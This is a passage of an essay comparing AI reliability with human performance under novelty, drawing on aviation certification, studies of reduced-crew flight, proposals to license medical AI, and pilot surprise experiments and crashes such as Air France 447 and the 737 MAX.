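Autonomy moves a system to the right of this table. A fault that needs only level B while a driver can easily take over may need level D once there is no driver. Rarity lowers the required level, because engineers can accept a higher failure rate in situations that seldom arise. That is reasonable for rare situations they know about, but hard to apply to novelty, since nobody can say how often a car will meet situations its designers haven't thought of.

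AI was far from these levels in 2020, when the best image classifiers got more than 1% of images wrong. Lohn calculates that a system processing ten images per second would need to be 99.999997% accurate to meet even the lowest level in aviation. This calculation has the same weakness as Vance's, because one misread image need not cause a failure if the system reads the next one correctly.

Engineers can also build a reliable system out of less reliable parts. In cars, two independent level B components can replace one at level D. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did something similar with language models. A model that gets 1% of steps wrong will usually fail within a few hundred steps, so they split a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves into single moves. For each move, they sampled answers until one was *k* votes ahead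 of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, and there is only one wrong answer competing with it, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, the vote picks the wrong move about once in 100 million steps, so the chance of getting all million moves right is about 99%. The system completed the puzzle without an error, and relatively small models were enough.

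This is an impressive answer to Marcus's complaint about long calculations, but it depends on the model usually being right. If *p* is 0.4, the same vote picks the right answer only about 16% of the time, which is worse than asking once. In a novel situation, the model's most likely answer may well be wrong. If GPT-5.5 tends to mistake ls20 for Breakout, voting over many attempts will probably make things worse. Meyerson and colleagues also assumed that someone had already divided the task into steps, which is often the hard part of an unfamiliar job.

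Absolute standards can also exclude an improvement. If Waymo's cars average 20 miles per hour, they have had roughly one serious crash per 4.5 million hours, against one per 230,000 hours for the human benchmark. A limit of one serious crash per million hours would allow the software and bar the average driver. A limit of one per billion hours would bar both, even though the software had 55 fewer serious crashes. Real standards apply to component faults rather than crashes, which other drivers often cause, but the choice of number matters in the same way. A regulator who sets a limit without considering who would otherwise do the driving could make the roads more dangerous.

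Lohn notes that critical systems and their certification have developed over a century to accommodate fallible people. Pilots and other operators qualify through tests and hours of experience, without having to demonstrate a failure rate. Lohn thinks the rules for software suit AI better than the rules for human operators for now, partly because engineers can test one program in depth but can't test every pilot that thoroughly.

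### How brittle AI is

Critics often call AI brittle, meaning that it works well within certain limits and breaks easily outside them. Lohn argues instead that the AI of 2020 didn't work well even within those limits by the standards of critical systems, and that its performance usually fell gradually outside them.

To show this, Lohn altered 1,000 photographs in ten ways, including blurring, darkening and covering parts of them, each at ten strengths. The five image classifiers he tested had trained on some altered photographs, such as rotated and rescaled ones, but not on the kinds of alteration in his test. Their performance mostly declined gradually as the alterations got stronger, though it dropped more suddenly for some. Many small patches, like falling snow, hurt performance more than one large patch covering the same area. Lohn did not test people on these pictures, so the experiment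 doesn't show whether the classifiers were more brittle than humans.

For speech there is a direct comparison, which Lohn takes from the published tests of a system called Deep Speech 2. These are some of the shares of words that the system and human listeners got wrong:

| Recording | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* text read aloud (1992 test set) | 3.10% | 5.03% |
| Indian accents | 22.89% | 22.15% |
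| European accents | 18.44% | 12.76% |
| Real background noise | 21.59% | 11.84% |

Lohn concludes that the system was less robust than people but that its decline was gradual and comparable in size to theirs. That seems generous, because the AI's error rate rises about sevenfold between the first row and the last, while the human rate slightly more than doubles. The system made fewer errors than people on clear speech but nearly twice as many in noise. It is an old system, and its training may have included similar accents and noise, so these are not clean tests of novelty. But they do show how an AI could outperform people on routine work and still fall well short of them when conditions change.

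Lohn proposes setting separate failure rates for different degrees of novelty, from situations close to the training data to those very far from it. A system would then have to qualify on unfamiliar cases as well as on average. Certifiers would still need to estimate how often each degree of novelty occurs. It would help if the AI could detect situations it can't handle and hand over to a person, but Lohn points out that this isn't always possible. For example, a car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger.

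## The case for comparing AI with licensed and supervised human work

A cardiologist who finds an unfamiliar rash on a patient usually sends the patient to a dermatologist. Some people accept the "humans fail too" reply and agree that AI and humans should get equal treatment, but they think arrangements like this one justify restricting AI. Society already limits what people may do and has colleagues check their work, because people fail outside their competence. In this view, equal treatment would mean licensing an AI for a defined scope and having someone supervise it.

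If they are right, the reductio wrongly assumes that pilots and physicians do open-ended work alone every day. They do meet novel situations at work, but an airline pilot has another pilot in the next seat and a physician can call a specialist. The good record of airlines and hospitals would then reflect the whole arrangement, and would be little evidence of how one person would do without it.

### Limits on what people may do alone

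A professional licence usually allows much less than the job title suggests. To be licensed in the United States, a physician must earn an accredited degree, pass national exams and complete supervised training. Each hospital then decides which procedures she may perform there, reviews her results and can suspend that permission, according to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

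Pilots need a type rating, which permits them to fly a particular type of aircraft. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, describe the extra European conditions for flying without a second pilot. The pilot needs a minimum number of hours before flying alone at night or on instruments. For instrument flight, the aircraft must have an autopilot that can at least hold altitude and heading. A HondaJet, a small business jet, must also carry the handbooks of normal and emergency procedures, and nobody may significantly change its cockpit without approval. The permission to fly therefore depends on both the pilot and the equipment.

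Such limits work only if someone enforces them. On 28 September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration said it would stop granting exemptions that let one person fly certain Cessna Citation jets certified for two pilots. The National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that the agency had found incomplete records, training on devices that the exemptions didn't allow, and falsified records of pilots' checks.

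The agency also estimated that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of other Citations that meet the rules for small aircraft. Each aircraft in both groups had one pilot, so the comparison doesn't show what a second pilot adds. It suggests that someone who is safe alone in one aircraft may be less safe alone in a similar one, though the pilots and the age of the aircraft may also have differed.

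### The European study of smaller crews

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in jets or in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft makers are interested in relaxing this requirement, and there are two main proposals. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot flies during the cruise while the other sleeps. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), there is only one pilot from take-off to landing.

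The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on both, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The test was an equivalent level of safety, meaning that anyone proposing a new arrangement must show it is as safe as the one it replaces.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, listed situations that a crew may meet in the cruise, from a routine radio call to a fuel leak or a hijacking. For each one, they considered what two pilots do today and asked whether a machine or a procedure could do the work of one of them. They did not try to estimate accident rates for eMCO. Their evidence came from published research, industry interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. In the simulators, the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up properly and get a briefing. Today's rules let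 one pilot nap during the cruise for at most 45 minutes.

They could not find an adequate substitute for several things the second pilot does, such as noticing that a colleague is ill. In a 1971 experiment that simulated subtle incapacitation, pilots noticed after 90 seconds on average and always within four minutes. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that can measure every kind of incapacitation. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but would often notice later than a co-pilot, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew. Drowsiness is a particular concern. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot segment, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

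The companion report on single-pilot operations (SiPO) gives American accident data from the 1980s. On charter and other on-demand flights, 32 cases of incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because accident records are likely to miss solo pilots who felt ill for a while and landed anyway.

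Pilots also check each other's decisions. During a simulated medical emergency in the cabin, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. The two pilots corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision with a standard method (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check). This example shows how a colleague can help, but not how often, because it involves a single pilot and we don't know how often two-pilot crews make the same mistake. Software could check some predictable tasks, but a pilot flying alone would have to check the rest of her work herself, and whatever caused an error may also stop her from noticing it.

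Waking the other pilot is a poor substitute for having them in the cockpit. People can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. A procedure can tell the pilot to wait until this passes, but most participants in one of the experiments found such a procedure hard to follow, and several called a fixed waiting time unrealistic. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has only 15 to 30 seconds to act usefully. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time.

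Toilet breaks are also a problem for a pilot flying alone. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, but a lone pilot has to stay strapped in for longer than that.

Some results were more favourable to eMCO. Crews handled an engine fire about as well after an interrupted single-pilot segment as on a normal flight, although the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. Pilots who anticipated a problem and called their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited. The experiments were small, so neither result is very reliable.

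The conclusion was that equivalence with two pilots "can currently not be demonstrated", which is weaker than finding that eMCO is dangerous. Aircraft makers had not given details of the systems they plan to install, so Rutten and colleagues couldn't estimate how well those systems would work. EASA adds that the conclusion takes current cockpits as its reference. The burden of proof matters here because a regulator that required opponents to prove eMCO less safe might have allowed it on the same evidence.

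### A crew as the standard

eMCO failed because the standard was a crew. It would by definition have met a standard of one competent human, because the pilot left alone holds a full licence and flies a familiar aircraft with the autopilot on.

A second pilot mainly makes it more likely that someone corrects an error in time. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a pilot makes a serious error on one flight in 1,000 and a colleague catches nine out of ten of these errors. The crew then has one uncorrected error in 10,000 flights. An AI that replaced both pilots and made errors as often as one pilot, with nobody to catch them, would have ten times as many uncorrected errors as the crew.

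An AI that replaced only the second pilot would have to fly well and also notice when the other pilot made a mistake or became ill, and take over when necessary.

Single-pilot operations would need even more from the software. If the only pilot collapses near the ground, the aircraft has to take over almost at once, so it must be able to complete the flight by itself. The pilot would then be useful mainly for decisions in unforeseen situations, as Rutten and colleagues point out in the companion report. The pilot might have to make those decisions after hours of watching a screen, and they warn that researchers don't yet fully understand how such a sudden jump in workload affects decisions.

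The crew standard doesn't apply to every flight. Europe lets one pilot fly small aircraft commercially, partly because fewer people would die in a crash. Someone who wants to delegate low-stakes work to an AI can reasonably cite this to justify comparing the AI with one person.

Regulators have become more cautious since manufacturers first proposed smaller crews. In January 2025, EASA postponed its decision on them from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It has since shifted parts of its rulemaking from extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) to "smart cockpits", according to the American pilots' union (ALPA, 2025, *RCO Update*). EASA will consider removing a pilot only after the new equipment has been proven on normal two-pilot flights. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving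 towards AI requirements specific to each area of aviation.

Unions want a stricter test than equivalence. In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper for the 2025 assembly of the UN's aviation agency, the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) argue that any change must improve on the safety of two pilots and make nothing worse. They have jobs to protect, but their point about the burden of proof doesn't depend on that. They add that the purpose of extended minimum crew operations is to save money, not to solve a safety problem.

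### The reasonable person standard

Licensing determines in advance who may do a job, and courts decide afterwards whether someone was careful enough, often by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Rane (2024), in *Position: The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that AI researchers should make this standard an explicit goal for their models.

The reasonable-person standard is stricter than matching average human failure rates, since the average driver may occasionally text at the wheel but a reasonable driver wouldn't. Rane also wants researchers to look at the kinds of mistakes a model makes, not only the number. A mistake does less damage if people can understand it and work around it.

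In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack at the edge of his land and ignored his neighbour's warnings that it was a fire hazard. It caught fire and burned the neighbour's property. The man pleaded that he wasn't intelligent enough to have known better, but the court made him pay. Rane concludes that the people behind an AI can't excuse the harm it does by saying that everyone knows AI is erratic.

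In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), a young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit heater. A rat soaked in gasoline ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back into the machine, which exploded. The court held the company liable because an explosion was foreseeable, even though the rat's part in it was not. Similarly, a company that deploys AI may not know which unusual situation will cause its system to make mistakes, but it should still take precautions if it knows that such situations tend to cause them.

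This seems right as an account of responsibility, but a regulator can't use it to determine how reliable an AI has to be. Courts have resisted putting numbers on reasonableness. When a Nevada judge told a jury that "beyond a reasonable doubt" was about seven and a half on a scale of ten, the state's supreme court reversed the decision. What counts as reasonable also varies from place to place. Rane's example is an American system that searches drone footage of African parks for poachers and may not distinguish them from farmers defending their livestock.

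The standard gives some support to limits on scope. A reasonable person who has never done surgery doesn't attempt it, however well they might guess the next step. Rane treats human standards as a minimum, at least where an AI has power over people. Rane excludes systems that work in a closed setting such as Go, where we want moves that humans wouldn't think of.

### Proposals to license AI

Medicine has the most detailed proposals. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared over 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks, but a general model can be used for almost anything. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest licensing AI somewhat as we license clinicians, though they think letting it practise independently "may still be a stretch".

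As Penn LDI summarizes the proposal, an AI would pass national exams and then serve a supervised "residency" in accredited centres. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. A hospital committee would decide what the AI may do there and could switch it off. The AI would retake its tests every year, and a digital licensing board could put it on probation, require changes or revoke its licence.

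In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a form of licensing for AI that works with little or no supervision. Bergman described to Penn LDI how this might work in a rural clinic that has lost its physicians. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialty exams. Clinicians would then review its work on a set number of patients. After that, it might get a licence to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. It would hand over serious cases and anything outside its scope. The licence would last a year or two.

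To pass the exam in this scheme, an AI only has to match a typical candidate. The later stages make the scheme restrictive. Utah's prescription pilots already have something like the supervised stage.

People can agree that AI should have a licence and still disagree about nearly everything the licence would say, because licensing can also be a way to remove limits. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would create a licence for autonomous clinical AI and a board to oversee it. The board would need a two-thirds majority to pass any rule that restricts what the AI may do. This nearly reverses EASA's test, since it puts the burden on whoever wants to keep a safeguard. AI health companies are also lobbying for a single national licence, according to GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*.

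### Objections to copying human licences

Exams are a weak basis for licensing AI. Physicians who pass an exam tend to have related skills that it doesn't test, because they have been through similar training, but an AI that passes may not have those skills. Science-Based Medicine's *New Study on AI Clinical Decision Making* describes a test with 29 clinical cases and over 16,000 responses, in which models had to work through each case from possible diagnoses to treatment. They did much worse than they do on multiple-choice questions. Newer models may do better, but this gap is a reason not to license a model on its exam results.

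The residency is meant to deal with this by testing the AI on real patients. Bergman also considers local testing essential. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool that some hospitals bought to warn of sepsis, to show that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results elsewhere. But a supervised period consists mostly of common cases, so it provides the least evidence about novel ones. The same is true of a human resident's supervised period. We license her partly because we expect her to notice when a case is beyond her ability and ask for help, and nobody should assume that an AI will do the same without testing whether it does.

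A developer can also replace a model overnight with a single update, whereas a physician changes gradually. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, welcome the flexibility of licensing but ask who would have the expertise to run it and who would be liable for harm. They suggest that generative AI may make errors analogous to human ones, such as lapses in judgment. If so, supervisors used to human errors should be fairly good at catching them, but experience with residents may not help much if the errors are less like human ones.

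The other main objection is that limits can cause deaths by delaying care. Bergman argues that tools for existing physicians can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, so only AI that works largely unsupervised would add enough capacity. Someone who now waits weeks for an appointment could see a licensed AI instead. This is Mollick's counterfactual argument applied to the licence. Supervision may also do direct harm. In *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel expects that as models become more accurate, keeping a human in the loop could worsen their performance. That would happen if physicians overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

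Caution does less harm in aviation than in medicine. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit from eMCO unless regulators also changed the limits on flying hours, and keeping a second pilot doesn't cause deaths. EASA can therefore wait for proof without losing much, but a county without a physician can't. This is a good reason not to require an AI there to match a full clinical team, but it doesn't justify dropping scope limits. A regulator could license the AI early for the tasks that nobody else is doing and delay licensing it for the rest.

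### Where the three views disagree

All three views accept that both people and AI fail under novelty. Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions about the facts:

- How badly do people fail under novelty? If they do almost as well as on routine work, an AI that collapses in strange situations is far from matching them. If they do very badly, the human standard is easy to meet, but there is also more reason to restrict the humans.
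- Do people recognize that they are in a novel situation? Referral depends on this, and so does waking the other pilot. If people notice and an AI doesn't, the AI may do more harm even when it makes no more errors.
- Does AI fail on the same cases as people? If it does, their errors are correlated, and a human supervisor will miss many of the AI's mistakes. If it doesn't, a supervisor can catch more of them, but an exam designed for people may not test the cases on which the AI fails.
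- How often does novelty occur? An AI that is slightly better than people at routine work and much worse at novel work could reduce total harm if novel cases are rare enough, and increase it if they aren't.

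## How pilots perform in upsets and unexpected failures

Airline flying is a good starting point for studying how badly people fail under novelty. Airlines drill their pilots in emergencies and test them every six or twelve months, so the remaining failures are hard to blame on a lack of basic competence. Flight recorders also let investigators reconstruct a pilot's mistakes second by second, which is rarely possible with a physician's mistakes.

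Most of the experiments concern upsets, which are unintended aircraft states outside normal flight, such as a stall or an extreme bank. Researchers who study them distinguish surprise, a mismatch between events and what the pilot expected, from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden and intense. A slow fuel leak can surprise a pilot without startling her, and a loud bang can startle her even if she knew it was coming.

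### The same stall, expected and unexpected

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) put 20 airline pilots through the same simulated stall twice, once with a warning and once without. The pilots averaged about 7,000 flying hours. Beforehand, they had a 20-minute briefing on stall recovery and practised on eight upsets, four of which were stalls. They repeated the last one until they got it right, so the skill was very fresh when they were tested.

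For the expected stall, the researchers told the pilot that the aircraft would stall at a certain landmark. For the unexpected one, they led him to believe that stall practice was over and a new part of the session, about illusions of motion, had begun. They asked him to climb when he reached an airfield and to notice how the pitch felt. About five seconds before he reached it, a tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots while the simulator trimmed the nose up. He was looking down at that moment at a scale beside the throttles to rate how sick he felt.

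Landman and colleagues scored each recovery on four criteria, which they took from the official US procedure:

| Criterion | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 pilots | 6 of 20 |
| Push the nose down before making large roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down early and long enough to keep the stall warning from coming back | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
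| Use the trim to help push the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| All four together | 46 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

No pilot met more criteria when surprised than when warned. The average time to the first response doubled, from 2.02 to 4.12 seconds. The largest drop was in the most important step, pushing the nose down first. One pilot who had met all four criteria in the expected stall was late to push the nose down in the unexpected one, and applied full aileron at the same time to stop the aircraft rolling.

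All 20 pilots nevertheless recovered both times, and none came near a critical safety limit. They lost an average of 1,693 feet of altitude when surprised and 1,508 feet when warned, and the recovery itself took about as long in both cases. Landman and colleagues called the pilots' overall performance adequate.

How badly people fail depends heavily on what we count. Pilots missed 34 of the 80 criteria when they expected the stall and 60 when they didn't, but crashed in neither case. The harm formula used earlier multiplies the chance of an error by the chance that nobody corrects it in time and by the damage. Surprise made errors much more common, but the pilots still corrected them in time. An evaluator who scored an AI system on whether it followed the procedure, and pilots on whether they survived, would be comparing different things.

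This doesn't show that surprised pilots are safe. If surprise caused one pilot in ten to lose the aircraft, a test with 20 pilots would still have about a 12% chance of showing no losses. A pilot who loses 1,700 feet has room to recover at cruising altitude, but would hit the ground if it happened shortly after take-off. The pilots' lives also weren't at stake, and they rated their anxiety about equally in the two conditions. Landman and colleagues warn that the fear in a real upset could make performance much worse.

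Other features of the experiment probably exaggerate the effect of surprise. The pilots were looking away from their instruments when the unexpected stall began, so part of the extra two seconds was distraction. The criteria were also strict, and were chosen partly because a computer could score them. A pilot who switched off the automatic throttle one second instead of two before pushing the nose down failed the first criterion. The warned pilots also missed many criteria, so half an hour of practice had evidently not made them proficient. Landman and colleagues accept that surprise might affect fully proficient pilots less.

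### Why surprise makes a known skill hard to use

The pilots knew how to recover from a stall, since they had done it minutes earlier. Landman and colleagues use the idea of a frame to explain the pilots' difficulty. A frame is a mental structure that connects what a person knows about a kind of situation with what to do in it. A pilot interprets the instruments through whichever frame is active. When the readings don't fit that frame, the pilot has to find a better one before the right procedure comes to mind.

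Changing frames takes effort and reasoning, and stress interferes with both. A pilot who fails to change frames may become confused, lose track of the situation, or adopt another wrong frame. A pilot who has been told about the stall changes frames in advance. One participant said afterwards that he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch".

The measurements mostly fit this account. On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots' ratings of surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4, while their ratings of startle rose only from 1.2 to 4.3. Heart rate went up by about 14 beats per minute in both conditions. So the main problem was probably not panic. However, the theory also predicts that confusion should rise, and the pilots' ratings of confusion went up only slightly, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

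This is a fairly mild kind of novelty, because once the pilot has recognized the stall, he can follow an existing procedure. A situation with no procedure would be much harder to handle.

Casner and colleagues found a similar effect in 2013 with 18 Boeing 747 pilots. Landman and colleagues write that these pilots had substantial difficulty applying learned procedures when surprised, and responded more slowly. They add that the 2013 experiment did not report a check on whether the pilots had actually been surprised.

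Pilots struggle with unexpected failures partly because they forget their training. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a 2005 experiment in which Au showed 16 Boeing 737 pilots a poster of a cockpit and described the signs of various failures. The pilots thought they were helping to design warning systems, so they had not studied beforehand. Although they were in no danger, they had trouble identifying the failures and choosing the right procedures, and they left out steps, added steps or did them in the wrong order.

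Au found that airline pilots study the emergency steps they must memorize only when a check is coming up. US Air Force pilots in the 1970s reviewed such steps at least three times a month, took a monthly test on them and could lose permission to fly if they failed. Both groups were licensed professionals, but the standard for an AI handling the same emergencies would be quite different depending on which group was the benchmark.

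### What varied practice changes

In a later simulator experiment, researchers tested whether varied, less predictable practice would help pilots in situations they hadn't practised. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type unfamiliar to most of them. Each pilot practised for about half an hour with the same kinds of failure, either a dead engine or a faulty rudder. For ten of them, the researchers said in advance what would fail and then repeated it. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the failures, varied the wind and the timing, and at first said only that something would go wrong.

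In the test, the right engine slowly lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with each problem separately but had not practised landing with both. To land safely, they had to work out that at low speed the remaining controls would be too weak to hold the aircraft straight, and then either approach faster or use less power.

| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
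|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 | 2 |
| Came down somewhere else | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 | 4 |

Three of the pilots from the predictable group responded to the loss of control by adding power, which made it worse.

This failure under novelty is much more serious than the one in the stall experiment, where everyone recovered. It is also some of the best evidence for the "humans fail too" reply, since eight out of ten professional pilots failed a task that combined two problems they had just practised. But the other ten pilots, who held the same kind of licence, had only one failure among them. An AI system that landed successfully half the time would do much better than the first group and much worse than the second. Both groups practised for the same length of time, so the difference came from how the practice was arranged.

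The researchers also gave both groups a surprise unrelated to engines or rudders, in which the airspeed indicator slowly began to read too low. The varied group did not do significantly better. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, which they could apply to a new case, but it did not make them better at unexpected events in general. The experiment was also small, with ten pilots per group, and it tested them right after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

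### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigators' final report, published in 2012, describes pilot behavior similar to that seen in the surprise experiments.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet with the captain on his rest break and two co-pilots in the cockpit. The airspeed readings began to disagree, probably because ice crystals had blocked the sensor probes. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

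The aircraft was still flyable. A crew that loses its airspeed readings can set a known pitch and engine power and wait, and valid readings were back within about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned a stall or did what the pilots in Landman's simulator had practised. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and didn't identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

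The investigators concluded that the crew never understood they were stalling, and thought surprise had played a large part. They also noted that the co-pilots had not trained in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. At one point the pilot at the controls said he had the impression they were going very fast, so he may have adopted a frame that was the opposite of the truth. The equipment made it harder to find the right frame. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the data as invalid and the stall warning stopped. If the pilot then lowered the nose, which was correct, the warning could start again.

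The accident is evidence against the idea that a crew will catch one pilot's errors. Three qualified pilots were in the cockpit for nearly three minutes, and none of them corrected the mistake. Colleagues who share a gap in training and see the same confusing instruments may well make the same mistake.

The autopilot on Air France 447 had already stopped flying when the crew began to fail, so it isn't fair to cite the accident as evidence that humans are worse than automation in strange situations, as people sometimes do. Designers make autopilots disconnect when the data become unreliable, so crews take over in the hardest cases, often with no time to prepare. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the autopilot disconnects on ten flights and the crews land nine of them safely. The accident record will then contain one human failure and no autopilot failures, although the autopilot disconnected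 ten times. The Air France 447 investigators looked at earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude, and those crews had kept control.

The selection effect doesn't prove that humans are better, either. Designers let the autopilot disconnect partly because they know a pilot is there. A system built to fly without a pilot would need a way to keep flying, such as holding a safe pitch and power, and it might have done this better than the crew of Air France 447. We can't judge such a system by an autopilot that wasn't designed for the job.

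Automation also affects how well humans perform when they take over. Chandra and colleagues describe a 1998 study by the American and European aerospace industry associations. It found that engines had become much more reliable over 20 years, but that accidents in which the crew responded wrongly to an engine problem had stayed about as frequent per departure. Crews were therefore probably mishandling a larger share of engine problems. One possible reason was that pilots no longer began their careers as flight engineers, a job that had made earlier pilots experts on engines.

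Another study in the same review is more encouraging. Roelen and Wever looked at 476 accidents from the 1990s and judged the crew's response inappropriate in 25% of cases involving the oldest aircraft and 4% of those involving the newest. They counted a response as inappropriate whenever it departed from the manufacturer's manual, even if the pilots had followed their airline's instructions. Because the two studies used different measures, we can't tell from them whether crews have become better or worse at handling failures overall. But they do suggest that the human standard in aviation changes with the aircraft that crews fly.

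### What the makers of the 737 MAX assumed about pilots

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed everyone on board, the automation by contrast kept acting when it should have stopped. Software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a single sensor gave false readings soon after take-off, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

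*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined how regulators had come to accept this design. Engineers assessing a possible fault have to assume how pilots will respond, and a fault that pilots will quickly recognize and correct counts as less dangerous. Flight Safety Foundation reported that the board was concerned that the pilots in the two accidents had not responded to MCAS as these assessments assumed. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in an NTSB press release that the aircraft's design had relied on these assumptions and that the pilots had faced several alarms at once. The board made seven recommendations because regulators were still using the same process for other aircraft.

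General FAA guidance can assume that pilots respond within seconds. Chandra and colleagues quote a flight-test guide that allows a pilot three seconds between recognizing an autopilot malfunction and starting to correct it during climb, cruise or descent. The guide allows one second during take-off and approach, when pilots should be watching closely.

Chandra and colleagues also describe a 1997 experiment in which Beringer and Harris gave light-aircraft pilots a malfunction similar to what MCAS did, except that the trim ran away nose up instead of nose down. The 25 pilots took 10.5 seconds on average to respond, and all but one took more than three seconds. They took 35 seconds on average to pull the circuit breaker, the only lasting fix, and the slowest pilot took nearly two minutes.

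These figures don't directly contradict the guidance. Beringer and Harris measured from the start of the fault, whereas the three seconds start once the pilot has recognized it. The participants also weren't airline pilots. But recognizing an unexpected failure may take most of the response time, and the three seconds exclude this step, which is the one surprise affects most.

On Lion Air 610, the false reading set off a stall warning as the nose wheel left the runway, and other alarms followed within seconds. The first officer couldn't remember the steps for unreliable airspeed and had trouble finding the checklist. Meanwhile, the captain was holding the nose up against MCAS but didn't tell the first officer how. When he handed over the controls, the first officer couldn't keep the nose up. Neither pilot had any training on MCAS.

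By the time of the Ethiopian crash, the FAA had told airlines how to deal with the problem. The crew didn't follow this guidance completely and tried four times to switch on the autopilot. The Ethiopian investigators thought the guidance's wording might have misled the crew into believing that switching on the autopilot would stop MCAS, but the NTSB thought the wording was clear.

One other crew had faced the same false readings, in the same aircraft on the flight before Lion Air 610. The captain noticed that his instruments disagreed with the first officer's, flew by hand, and the flight ended safely. The failure was therefore survivable, but it would be wrong to certify an aircraft on the assumption that every crew would do as well as this one. Sumwalt stressed that the NTSB's recommendations did not analyse what the accident pilots had done. Whether those pilots were good enough is a separate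 question from whether anybody had checked the assumption.

The same gap can appear when someone delegates work to an AI and relies on a person to step in. The arrangement is only as safe as that person's response to an unexpected failure, and a test in which they know a failure is coming will make it look safer than it is.

### Crews that saved the aircraft

Chandra and colleagues compared the two MAX crashes with three accidents in which everybody survived.

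On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, an Airbus A330 suddenly dropped twice while cruising because false data about the angle of the wing had combined with an error in the logic of the flight control software. Twelve people were seriously hurt, and many on board had not fastened their seat belts. The crew had no specific training for this and never worked out the cause. Warning messages kept returning faster than the crew could deal with them. But the captain noticed his displays were unreliable, flew by hand using the standby instruments and the first officer's, and landed as soon as he could.

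About two minutes after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of birds and lost almost all thrust in both engines, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). The pilots' checklist for losing both engines was meant for high altitude and was too long to finish, so they did as much of it as they could. The captain started the auxiliary power unit (a small extra engine that supplies electricity) from memory, well before the checklist called for it. He decided no runway was a safe option and landed in the Hudson River three and a half minutes after hitting the birds.

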